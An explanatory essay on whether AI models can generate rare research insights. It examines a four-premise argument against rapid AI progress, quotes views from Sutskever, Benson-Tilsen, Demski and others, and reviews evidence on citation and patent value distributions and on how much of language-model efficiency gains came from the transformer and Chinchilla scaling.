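# Rare breakthroughs in AI research and whether AI can produce them

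## The argument and what it claims

AI research is the work of designing, training and testing artificial intelligence systems. AI models now do part of this work, and forecasts of how fast AI will advance depend heavily on how much more of it they can take over. One argument for expecting slower progress is based on the history of the field. Its defenders hold that a few ideas account for most of what AI has achieved, and that a model that is good at the routine work between such ideas may still be unable to come up with one.

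In this argument, an insight is a new idea, question or framing that opens a line of work. The usual examples are the transformer, scaling laws and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Incremental work improves a known method or measure within an accepted framing. Much of it is also well specified, meaning that the goal is set in advance and success is easy to check. For example, the goal might be to make a training program run 10% faster.

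### The technology and the daily work

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units. During pre-training, developers run the model over a huge collection of text and adjust the parameters step by step so that the model assigns a higher probability to the fragment that actually comes next.

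In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. For each fragment of text, it computes a weighted average of information from other fragments, with weights that depend on what those fragments contain, so it can connect a pronoun with a name several pages back. During training it processes all the fragments of a text at once, which suits the graphics processors (GPUs) that developers use to train models.

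A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used to build it. In the best-known scaling laws, the model's prediction error L falls with the amount of computation C roughly as L = aC^(−b), where a and b are constants that researchers fit to experiments. If b is 0.05, every tenfold increase in computation cuts the error by about 11%. Companies could use such a formula to estimate how well a bigger model would perform before paying for it.

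Pre-training produces a model that continues text, and developers then train it further to make it useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the human judges with a program that grades the final answer. The model works through a problem in mathematics or programming, sometimes in thousands of steps, and training then makes the steps of successful attempts more likely.

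In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski debate how far this sequence of methods can go. Demski describes each method as having a higher limit than the last. Pre-training can at best match what people write down in quantity. RLHF, which reached the public with ChatGPT in November 2022, can at best produce what people recognise as a better answer. RLVR, the method behind the "reasoning models" that appeared from September 2024, needs no human judge where a program can check the answer, though any gain on other tasks depends on how well the training carries over.

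AI researchers' work combines ideas, experiments, engineering and interpretation. A researcher might suspect that a model learns more from the same text if the easy passages come first. To test this, she designs an experiment with two small models that differ only in the order of their training text. The engineering involves writing the code, getting it to run on many GPUs and finding out why it crashed. Finally, she interprets the result. A 1% gain may be noise or may disappear in a model a hundred times larger, and a failure may only mean that the code has a bug.

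Engineering takes up much of this time. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, calls most AI research "meat and potatoes" engineering and thinks models already do it well, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. The rest of the work is harder to measure. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to test models' judgement about which experiments to run, notes that many benchmarks cover engineering skills and few cover anything else.

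### The four premises

The argument has four premises, and different evidence would count against each.

1. Most of the value in AI research comes from a few insights. This is false if progress is mainly the sum of a great many small improvements.
2. Those insights take a kind or degree of thinking that incremental work does not. This is false if researchers regularly come upon them in the course of ordinary work.
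3. Models' strength at incremental, well-specified work is little evidence that they can do that thinking. This is false if the two abilities tend to rise together.
4. Further progress needs more such insights. This is false if larger and better-tuned versions of present methods are enough.

The conclusion is that automating incremental work will not speed AI progress much.

Nearly the whole argument appears in a scenario of slow progress in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can). In the scenario, AI companies apply AI to their own research with few internal barriers, yet the effect stays limited, because "AI is not generating the conceptual breakthroughs that are needed for further progress". The scenario invokes Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about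 speeding up one part of a process. If a share p of the time goes to work that becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose that incremental work takes up 80% of the time between one major advance and the next, and that models do it ten times faster. Progress then speeds up about 3.6 times. Even with infinitely fast models, the speedup could not exceed five times, because the other 20% would take as long as before. A fivefold speedup is still large, so "not much" follows only if waiting for insights takes up most of the time between advances. Premise 1 cannot establish this, since it concerns value and not time. An idea worth ten years of other work may have taken an afternoon. Defenders therefore have to rely on premise 4 and read it as a claim about delay.

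The argument has two further gaps. First, if success at well-specified work is only weak evidence that models can reach insights, the premises support doubt about fast progress more than they support a forecast of slow progress. Second, the argument leaves out the effect of models on human researchers. Benson-Tilsen, who defends a version of the argument, acknowledges that an opponent could grant that models are not very creative and still expect them to help people build creative AI within a couple of years. If a person reaches an insight a year earlier because models ran the experiments, automation has sped up progress even though no model had the idea.

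The premises are independent. An engineer could agree that the transformer mattered more than a thousand ordinary papers but see nothing special in the thinking behind it. To her, research resembles a lottery in which one ticket holds nearly all the money but took no more skill to buy than the others. She accepts premise 1 and rejects premise 2, and she expects models that try thousands of ideas to find some valuable ones. Dwarkesh Patel remarks in the interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that the transformer did not become famous at once and that its standing grew as people tested it with more and more computation, which fits her view.

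A mathematician could accept premises 1 and 2 but reject premise 3. He might think that insights are rare because few people have the ability to reach them, and that finding a hard proof takes the same ability, even though the goal is fixed and only the route is open. When models prove theorems that specialists could not, he would then expect more of them on open-ended questions. Universities make a similar assumption when they choose doctoral students partly by exam results.

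### Who holds versions of the view

The best-known statement of the argument comes from Ilya Sutskever, who co-authored AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that drew the field to large neural networks. He later co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In the interview with Patel in November 2025, Sutskever called the years from 2012 to 2020 an "age of research", in which people tried many things to see what worked. An "age of scaling" followed from 2020 to 2025, when companies put more data and computation into one recipe because it was a low-risk way to invest. But text for pre-training is finite, and Sutskever doubted that a further hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He concluded that the field was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

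Sutskever thinks ideas are now the bottleneck, partly because earlier breakthroughs needed little computation by today's standards. The AlexNet team used two GPUs, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, which he estimated were equivalent to roughly two of today's GPUs. By that measure, many organisations have for years had enough computation to test a new idea, but they lack the idea. He complained that there were "more companies than ideas by quite a bit".

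Sutskever also supported premise 3 with an analogy. One student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. Another practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second student would have the better career, and Sutskever compared current models to a more extreme version of the first. Developers collect every competition problem they can find, generate more and train models on all of them, so a high score is a poor guide to how well a model will do at anything else. He also suspected that companies design some of their reinforcement learning with the published tests in mind. The analogy is persuasive for any test that resembles the training material, but less so when a model solves a problem that nobody had solved before.

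Sutskever's position is milder than his slogan. According to an update to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he clarified after the interview that scaling would keep bringing improvements and progress would not stall, but "something important" would still be missing. He expected AI that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. He also acknowledged that his periods are loose, and both ChatGPT and the first reasoning models fall inside the "age of scaling". He has a stake in the claim through his company, SSI. In July 2026 he said that SSI had research "worthy of scaling up", and the chipmaker Nvidia invested after seeing some of it. But the company had released no notable model or paper, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), so outsiders cannot yet judge whether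 the missing idea exists.

Benson-Tilsen makes the stronger claim that many ideas are missing. "To make a very strong mind, you need a bunch of algorithmic ideas," he writes. Evolution found them through an immense search, with rich feedback on which designs grew into capable minds, and in his view people have found few of them so far. He gives three reasons to doubt that current models are close to a very strong mind: they do poorly on truly novel tasks, they need far more data than people do, and they achieve much less on novel problems than a person with the same knowledge would. He wrote this in 2025, and later results could most easily overturn the first reason. He also asks what justifies the common inference that, because models succeed at more and more novel tasks, they will eventually reach full creativity. That question doesn't depend on whether models still do poorly on novel tasks.

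*Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article in the news publication Transformer, surveys several founders who have started companies based on related doubts. Before leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun said that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). His start-up, AMI Labs, works on systems that learn how the world behaves from sights and sounds as well as words, and that can predict the results of their own actions. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build systems that learn from their own experience without imitating human data. Both founders are betting on premise 4, that the next stage needs a different method.

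Yuan Cao of Unreasonable Labs comes closer to premises 2 and 3. He compares a language model to a net that gets denser with more data but always has holes. He argues that the model can recombine what it has stored but cannot, by itself, produce truly new ideas. His company's showpiece was a strong, light and flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, produced something similar when Transformer's writer and editor gave it the same problem, and scientists had been publishing on such structures for decades. The example therefore does not show that Cao's system can do what a language model cannot.

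Other sceptics concentrate on training. *A Bear Case* predicts that reinforcement learning on language models will not generalise much beyond domains where answers are easy to verify. It also predicted that longer chains of reasoning would not lead to mathematics being "solved", but the results of 2026 count heavily against this. Dwarkesh Patel's essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* notes that AI companies pay suppliers to build practice environments for web browsers and spreadsheets, and argues that this would be pointless if models were about to learn such things on the job. Understanding AI's *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”* applies a similar doubt to research. It argues that human scientists pick up patterns from their experiments and use them to form new pictures of the world, and that systems built on today's language models cannot learn from experiments in the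 same rich way.

### Who rejects it

Demski agreed with Benson-Tilsen in 2025 that models did poorly on novel tasks and needed too much data. By Benson-Tilsen's account, he still gave roughly even odds to rapidly self-improving general AI by 2029. He based this partly on RLHF and RLVR, which he took as evidence that companies can change their methods when the old ones stop working, so the need for new ideas doesn't necessarily mean a long wait. Another participant in the debate had compared the obstacles to a game of whack-a-mole, in which new shortcomings keep appearing. Demski replied that developers can keep trying after repeated failures, and that models need only become good enough at the most important parts of research to take over the work of fixing the remaining shortcomings.

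Clark (2026) goes further in *Import AI 455*, putting the chance at 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. According to The Decoder, he granted that no AI system had yet produced a shift on the scale of the transformer, so his forecast cannot rest on a record of machine insight. It draws support from how much of the work is engineering, which describes how researchers spend their time and is compatible with premise 1.

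Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that, once AI can do all of AI research, better software alone could plausibly make progress faster and faster, even on a fixed stock of chips. This analysis assumes a level of automation that sceptics say models may never reach, so it answers them only if full automation includes insight. The *AI 2027* forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues describes how models could reach that level. As Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* summarises it, strong coding agents develop into research agents with a better understanding of experiments, and progress goes from twice its normal speed to as much as a hundred times. If premise 3 is right, coding agents may not develop in this way.

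Some people also doubt premises 1 and 4. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* raises the possibility that progress to AGI will be a long grind with no key insights, even in hindsight. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is undecided on premise 4. In remarks that Transformer quotes, he put the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at about 50%, and said that existing techniques might otherwise reach AGI with some innovation.

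### What models can do in December 2026

The AI models in this dispute are more capable than those of 2024. They now carry out many long software tasks without supervision. Raffel (2026), in *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse*, described giving a model a basic outline of some machine-learning experiments and leaving it to run them. The Decoder reports that agents at Anthropic have beaten the company's own baselines on a small safety research problem. Models have also settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reports that in November 2026 a research system from the start-up Physical Superintelligence, running on an unreleased Anthropic model, proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by its third day of work. Clark, in *Import AI 480*, took the proof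 as a sign that it is becoming unremarkable for computers to extend human knowledge. Linford also reports that, according to evaluators, Anthropic's pace has doubled.

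## How unequal the value of research is

Premise 1 of the argument is that most of the value in AI research comes from a few insights. No one can measure the value of an idea directly, so people who study science and invention use substitutes, mainly a paper's citations and a patent's earnings. Both vary enormously. Whether the top few papers or patents account for most of the total depends on the substitute used and on how large the very largest values are.

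### The mathematics of top shares

Many people own a hundred times the average wealth, but no adult is three times the average height, so wealth is said to have a heavy tail and height a thin one. Formally, a distribution has a heavy tail if the proportion of cases above a value x shrinks more slowly, as x grows, than any exponential curve e^(−tx) with t above zero.

The simplest example is the Pareto distribution, or power law. Every case is worth at least some minimum m, and the proportion worth more than x is (m/x)^α, where α is the tail index. Half as many cases exceed 200 as exceed 100 if α is 1, and a quarter as many if α is 2.

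The share of the total that goes to the top fraction p follows in three steps.

1. The cutoff for the top fraction is the value c at which (m/c)^α = p, so c = m·p^(−1/α).
2. In a Pareto distribution with α above 1, the cases above any cutoff c have an average value of c·α/(α−1). The average over all cases is m·α/(α−1).
3. The top fraction's share is p times the first average divided by the second, which comes to p·p^(−1/α), or p^(1−1/α).

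With α = 1.5, the top 1% of cases account for 0.01^(1/3), or about 22%, of the total. With α = 1.1, they account for about 66%. As α falls towards 1, the share approaches 100%, and at 1 or below the distribution has no finite average. The average of a sample then never settles as more cases are added, because eventually one is large enough to move it.

*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* applies the same formula to wealth in the United States, where the tail index is about 1.1, and finds that the richest 20% should hold about 86%. (Many papers give the exponent of the density curve, which is the tail index plus 1. The figures here are all tail indices.)

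Two other distributions are useful for comparison. In an exponential distribution, which marks the border between thin and heavy tails, the top fraction p holds p(1 − ln p) of the total value. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Lognormal distributions appear when many independent factors multiply. If a paper's impact were the product of the importance of its question, the soundness of its method and the size of its audience, a paper somewhat better on each would end up far ahead.

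| Distribution | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6% | 33% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 9% | 39% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.14 | 12% | 44% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.5 | 20% | 59% |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 10% | 32% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 22% | 46% |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 66% | 81% |

A wide lognormal distribution gives the top 1% of research about as much of the total value as a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 does. The two differ further out in the tail, among one-in-a-million cases.

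### Why the largest cases stay uncertain

It is hard to tell from data whether a distribution is a power law or a lognormal. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line and a lognormal is a curve that bends gradually downwards, but a short stretch of the curve also looks straight. The difference is clearest at the highest values, where there are very few cases.

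If citations follow the lognormal with σ = 1.14, a power law with the same slope at the top 1% has a tail index of about 2.3. The two curves give similar results for the one-in-a-thousand paper, which has 2.4 times as many citations as a paper at the edge of the top 1% under the lognormal and 2.7 times as many under the power law. For the one-in-a-million paper, the figures are 16 and 51, a difference of about a factor of three. A researcher with a few thousand papers could not tell which curve was right. The expected gain from a longer search also depends on the curve, because the best of many draws improves faster under a power law.

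*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) shows how common the problem is. In one test on artificial data, samples of 100 points from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential all looked roughly straight on such a graph, and a statistical test could not rule out the power law for any of them. The paper also examines 24 real data sets that other researchers had suspected of following power laws, including earthquakes, city populations and book sales. A power law was plausible for 17 of them, but it was clearly better than every alternative only for the frequency of words in English. The lognormal remained possible for almost all the data sets.

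### Citations

*How Popular is Your Paper?* (Redner, 1998) counted the citations that 783,339 scientific papers from 1981 had received by June 1997. Nobody had cited 47% of them, and more than 80% had ten citations or fewer, while 64 papers had more than 1,000. The 2,103 papers with more than 200 citations were 0.3% of the total and received at least 6% of all citations. Redner concluded that the top of the distribution probably followed a power law with a tail index of about 2. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* refitted the same data with a more reliable method and found an index of about 2.2 for papers with at least 160 citations, but a lognormal fitted equally well.

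Fields differ greatly in how much their members cite. *Universality of citation distributions* (Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, 2008) compared 14 disciplines and found that the average paper from 1999 had about 6 citations in mathematics and about 39 in developmental biology. After each paper's count was divided by the average for its field and year, all the disciplines fell close to a single lognormal curve with σ² = 1.3 (the σ of 1.14 in the table). On that curve, the top 1% of papers hold about 12% of citations. This figure is typical but not universal, since a larger study, *Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011), found quite a few fields that did not fit the curve.

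These studies used journal articles, but computer scientists publish much of their work elsewhere. Okamura (2021), in *Scientometric engineering*, therefore studied 1.6 million papers on the preprint server arXiv, including almost 400,000 in computer science. A lognormal distribution again described the citations well overall. A power law fitted only roughly the most-cited 2% of papers.

Newer figures from computer science vary. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) covers 1,046 papers from a Brazilian AI conference. The median paper had 2 citations, the average was 6.5, and the top 1% received 27% of all citations. But that 1% is only about ten papers, so one or two highly cited ones could account for much of the share. *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (2025) examines ten computer science conferences and finds less inequality. The ten most-cited papers at each conference, a little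 under a fifth of those accepted, received 47% of citations on average, while the lognormal with σ = 1.14 would give the top fifth about 62%. Perhaps reviewers had already rejected many of the papers that nobody would have cited.

If citations measured value, the top 1% of papers would hold between a tenth and a quarter of the total, which is a large share for so few papers but well under half.

Citation counts also depend on things other than value. *Citation Statistics from 110 Years of Physical Review* finds that the rate at which a physics paper gains new citations is nearly proportional to the number it already has. One explanation is that authors find papers through the reference lists of other papers, so a paper already on many lists is added to more. Two equally good papers can end up with very different citation counts because one was cited more early on.

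Authors who are central in the network of collaborations also receive more citations, according to *Beyond Content* (2025), which analyses 17,942 papers from the three main machine-learning conferences. But adding information about the network to a model that predicted citations from other features reduced its error by only 2.4% to 4.8%. Central authors may also do better work, and the comparison cannot fully separate this from the effect of fame.

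Citation counts also depend on the size and habits of a field. According to Victoria Bela of the *South China Morning Post*, a *Nature* analysis found that the most-cited paper of this century introduced ResNets, a design that made it practical to train neural networks with many layers. It has more citations than papers on some of the century's most famous discoveries. The paper was important, but its lead also reflects how many people work in AI and how easily they can use the design.

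### Patents and money

Money measures one kind of value more directly. *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions* (Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel, 1997) used owners' estimates of what their German patents were worth. The patents all had a 1977 application date, and their owners had kept them in force for the full term. The most valuable patents accounted for a large fraction of the total value, and a lognormal fitted the top of the distribution better than a Pareto did.

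Silverberg and Verspagen (2004), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, agreed that the distributions resemble a lognormal overall but argued that the tails are heavier. For several of their data sets they used the Hill estimator, which uses only the largest cases. It averages the logarithms of these cases' ratios to a cutoff, and the reciprocal of that average is the tail index. The index was between 3 and 5 for the number of citations that patents received from later patents, and around 0.7 for financial returns, such as Harvard's income from patent licences.

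An index of 0.7 is below 1, so the average return may not exist and the formula for top shares no longer applies. A single invention could then be worth a substantial fraction of all the others combined. The answer depends partly on where one decides the tail begins, according to Sanditov's (2005) description of the dispute in *Patent Citations, the Value of Innovations and Technological Trajectories*. Neither side has been able to settle the dispute because that choice concerns a small number of very valuable patents.

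Harhoff, Narin and colleagues (1999), in *Citation Frequency and the Value of Patented Innovation*, surveyed the owners of 964 inventions and found that the more valuable patents tended to receive more citations. Citations therefore give some idea of which inventions are worth more, but Silverberg and Verspagen's figures imply that citations greatly understate the differences in value.

*Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) compares eight data sets on the returns from inventions by companies and universities. The top 10% of inventions accounted for between 48% and 93% of the total returns. If the returns followed a Pareto distribution throughout, the tail index would be about 1.5 for the 48% share and 1.03 for the 93% share. It is fair to say that the top tenth produced most of the value in nearly every data set, but not that a handful of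 inventions did.

The largest study, *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2017), used share prices to value 1.8 million patents that American companies received between 1926 and 2010. It measured how far each company's shares moved relative to the market over the three days after the US patent office announced a patent. It then estimated how much of the movement came from the patent, multiplied that by the company's market value and adjusted for the fact that investors already partly expected the patent. The median patent was worth $3.2 million in 1982 dollars, the average $10.4 million, and a patent at the 99th percentile $121 million.

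These figures imply that the top 1% of patents held at least 12% of the total value. The upper half of the distribution is close to a lognormal with σ of about 1.5, which would put the top 1%'s share nearer 20%. The method probably hides some of the inequality, because Kogan and colleagues divided the value equally among patents that a company received on the same day, so a brilliant patent and a useless one could be assigned the same value. Part of the measured inequality comes from company size, because a given percentage change in share price is worth more at a large company.

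These figures all measure what an invention is worth to its owner. A minor advance can earn a fortune if its patent keeps competitors out of a market, while an idea that everyone can use for free may earn its discoverer nothing. Kogan and colleagues illustrate the gap between private and scientific value with a 2001 IBM patent for reserving a place in the queue for an aeroplane's toilet. Later patents cited it 21 times, which put it in the top 20% for its year, but IBM's share price did not rise, and the company eventually stopped paying to keep the patent in force.

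### Value before and after the fact

Almost all of this evidence concerns what ideas turned out to be worth. The value someone could reasonably have expected an idea to have when it was proposed can follow a completely different distribution.

If the outcomes of a million research projects all came from the same Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, a funder would have no reason to prefer one project to another beforehand, yet the top 1% would end up with about 22% of the total value. The final distribution would be the same if an expert had ranked every project correctly at the start. Unequal outcomes therefore don't show that anyone could have picked the winners in advance. Evidence on that has to come from elsewhere, such as forecasts that people made at the time or whether the same researchers succeed repeatedly.

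Share prices are one such forecast, since investors set them when a patent is new. In November 2001 Amazon received a patent on using shoppers' electronic carts to generate recommendations. Its shares rose 34% in two days, and investors seem to have judged the idea well. Across all patents, share prices predict later citations less well. Kogan and colleagues' results imply that, among patents of the same technology and year, one with twice as many later citations was worth about 13% more on the day it was granted. Among patents that the same company received in the same year, the difference fell to about 0.3%.

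This could mean that investors can tell which companies do important research but not which of their inventions will matter, though the measurement is too rough to be sure. The study estimates that patents account for only about 1.5% of the variation in share prices over the three days, and dividing the value equally among a company's patents from the same day hides differences between them. Investors were also trying to predict profits rather than citations.

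When nobody can pick the winners, funders usually support many projects and rely on the average, but this works badly when the distribution of results has a heavy tail. Halving the uncertainty about the average result takes four times as many projects if the distribution is thin-tailed, eight times as many if it is Pareto with α = 1.5, and about 2,000 times as many if it is Pareto with α = 1.1. Scherer and Harhoff concluded that even a large portfolio leaves considerable risk, and that a research programme with many failures may still be good if it has a few big successes.

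Even in hindsight, an idea's value depends on more than the idea itself. Sanditov quotes the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, who observed that an invention often brings its benefits only after several others have been made. Rosenberg thought this made it "exceedingly difficult to predict the flow of benefits from any single invention". The bicycle boom of the 1890s needed pneumatic tyres and ball bearings, and good ball bearings needed precision grinding machines. In Sanditov's own model, an idea becomes more valuable each time inventors build on it, which attracts more inventors to it. The model reproduces the distribution of patent citations well, so part of an idea's eventual lead over other ideas may come from the work that others chose to do on it.

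Citation counts record little of the value that later improvements add to an idea. If an idea becomes practical only after twenty improvements, people who use the improved version may cite the original paper and few of the twenty that followed. The original then gets credit for the later work, and the value of research looks more concentrated than it was. Citation counts can also give an original paper too little credit. Once an idea is in every textbook, people stop citing its source, so the papers that introduced the most basic ideas can have modest counts. Dividing credit more fairly would require measuring how much each improvement added, which researchers can do for some AI methods by removing the components one at a time.

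## How much of AI progress came from a few ideas

Experiments that compare models with and without a given method suggest that two changes may account for most of the gains in pre-training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. This supports premise 1 in that area, but the result depends on a long extrapolation and leaves out RLHF, reasoning models and most improvements in training data.

### Measuring methods in computation

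The usual measure of an improvement in method is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the computation needed to reach the same performance. If a model needs 600 units of computation with an old method and 200 with a new one, the gain is 3×. Formally, the gain is a function f(C), where the new method with computation C/f(C) matches the old method with computation C. The improvement is scale-independent if f(C) is the same at every scale, and scale-dependent if it varies, for example from 3 for a small model to 100 for a large one.

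Researchers usually assume that gains from different methods multiply, so they divide the credit on a logarithmic scale. If one method gives a 10× gain and another gives 100×, the total is 1,000×, and the first gets one third of the credit and the second gets two thirds.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard test texts. They fitted a scaling law in which the error also falls with the calendar year:

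L = E + (A/N^α)·e^(−a(Y−Y₀)) + (B/D^β)·e^(−b(Y−Y₀))

L is the model's prediction error, N its number of parameters, D the amount of training text and Y the year, counted from a reference year Y₀. E is the error that no model can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other letters are fitted constants. The two exponential factors represent better methods, since they lower the error over time even if N and D stay the same.

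On this estimate, the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of roughly 22,000× over the whole period. The halving time is very uncertain, and Ho and colleagues give a 90% range of about 2 to 22 months in the published version. Developers also used about ten million times more computation by the end of the period. Extra computation therefore contributed more than better methods did on a logarithmic scale, no matter how few ideas those methods came from.

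The same estimate attributes only about three of the eleven years of progress to two ideas, the transformer and a later correction to scaling laws known as Chinchilla scaling. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a summary by Epoch AI, the research organisation that ran the study, credits the transformer with almost two years' worth of progress and Chinchilla scaling with 8 to 16 months. But the formula assumes that methods improve smoothly, and Epoch AI warns that it cannot reliably estimate the effect of any single innovation.

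### Taking the gains apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000× gain piece by piece. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. They replaced each component of a small modern transformer (3.6 million parameters) with an older version and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same error.

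| Newer component | What it affects | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer instead of after it | Where the network rescales its internal numbers | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | How training adjusts the parameters | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | How the network represents word order | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU | The formula for a unit's output | 1.17× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | How the size of the adjustments changes during training | Under 1.05× |

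The gains were even smaller in combination. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the step from the older LSTM design to the transformer, gives a predicted total of 21.7×, but the measured total was 7.9×. For four changes made since 2017, the predicted total was 3.55× and the measured total was 1.33×. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the old engine, and an engineer who blamed that engine for the whole loss would overrate the modern one. Anyone who adds up the gains reported in separate papers is likely to overrate incremental work in the same way.

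Similarly, in a 2021 Google study, Sharan Narang and colleagues tested many published modifications of the transformer in the same setup and found that most did not meaningfully improve performance.

Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other papers for changes they had not tested: 2× for mixture of experts (a design in which only some parts of the network work on each fragment of text), 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into fragments. This brought the total to only about 76×, while the earlier estimate was nearly 300 times as large.

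Scale could explain most of the difference. An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, reads a text one fragment at a time and carries a summary forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and found that the transformers improved faster with more computation. Apart from the error that no model can remove, the LSTM's error fell as C^(−0.067) and the transformer's as C^(−0.093), where C is the computation used in training. An LSTM therefore needs computation proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39, to match a transformer trained with C. The transformer's efficiency gain grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4 times with every tenfold increase in its computation. In the experiments, the gain rose from about 8× at a high error level to 29× at a lower one. The newer components hardly changed the exponent.

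Chinchilla scaling, a rule for dividing extra computation between a larger model and more training text, also matters more at larger scales. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of the extra computation to enlarge the model. With a hundred times more computation, their formula gives about 29 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow about tenfold, and trained a model called Chinchilla on that basis. Kaplan's recommendation was wrong partly because it was based on small models, where the mistake made little difference.

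Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 arithmetic operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and calculated a total gain of about 3,360×. The change from LSTMs to transformers contributed 352×, Chinchilla scaling 3.7× and everything else 2.6×. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the gain and Chinchilla scaling for 16%, for a combined 88%.

This gives a different explanation for steady yearly gains. The computation behind notable models grew about 4.1× a year, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with it. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that all use mixture of experts. Their gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their gain over ordinary transformers stays at 2×. Apparently steady progress can therefore come from one invention and growing computation, though the invention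 would have helped far less without that growth.

### How reliable the 88% is

All the models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the largest training runs used roughly 10^17 operations. The curves had to be extended about 100,000-fold to reach the scale of 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the error at 10^16 operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain, so the conclusion that progress was concentrated in a few changes is more robust than the estimate of the total gain.

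*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI essay by one of the researchers behind the 22,000× estimate, discusses an earlier version of the paper, which extrapolated to 10^23 operations and found a gain of over 20,000×. The essay objects that a pattern among tiny models may not hold for large ones, because the dependence on scale may itself change with scale.

The comparison also depends on a single LSTM design with one layer. A two-layer version did worse, but few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, while many have spent years working out how to train large transformers. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap. If so, some of the progress credited to the transformer as a single idea came from extensive later tuning.

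The 88% is also a share of the 3,360×, and the earlier estimate was 6.5 times larger. If many small improvements accounted for the whole difference, the two changes' share would still be about 72%.

The difference may not need explaining, though, if the earlier estimate was too high. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) points out that the formula treats every lab in a given year as equally good, but labs choose how much data and computation to use partly based on how good their methods are. If the labs with the best methods also train on the most data, the formula attributes some of the gains from methods to data and underestimates progress in methods. It overestimates that progress if labs with better methods see less need to spend on data and computation. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year could appear as 16.5%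 or 93%.

Some evidence suggests that the estimate is too high. Experiments that keep the method fixed put β, the exponent for data, at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by β, so Whitfill's first guess is that the rate is about nine times too high. Dividing the rate by nine would reduce 22,000× to its ninth root, or about 3×. That is less than the 7.9× that Gundlach and colleagues measured directly on tiny models, so the full correction is probably too large. Whitfill also notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

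Newer estimates of the speed of progress still differ. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the yearly gain between 4× and 8×, depending on the models and method of comparison, but had too little data to test whether the gain depends on scale. The Epoch AI essay's best guess, which includes training after pre-training, is about 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×.

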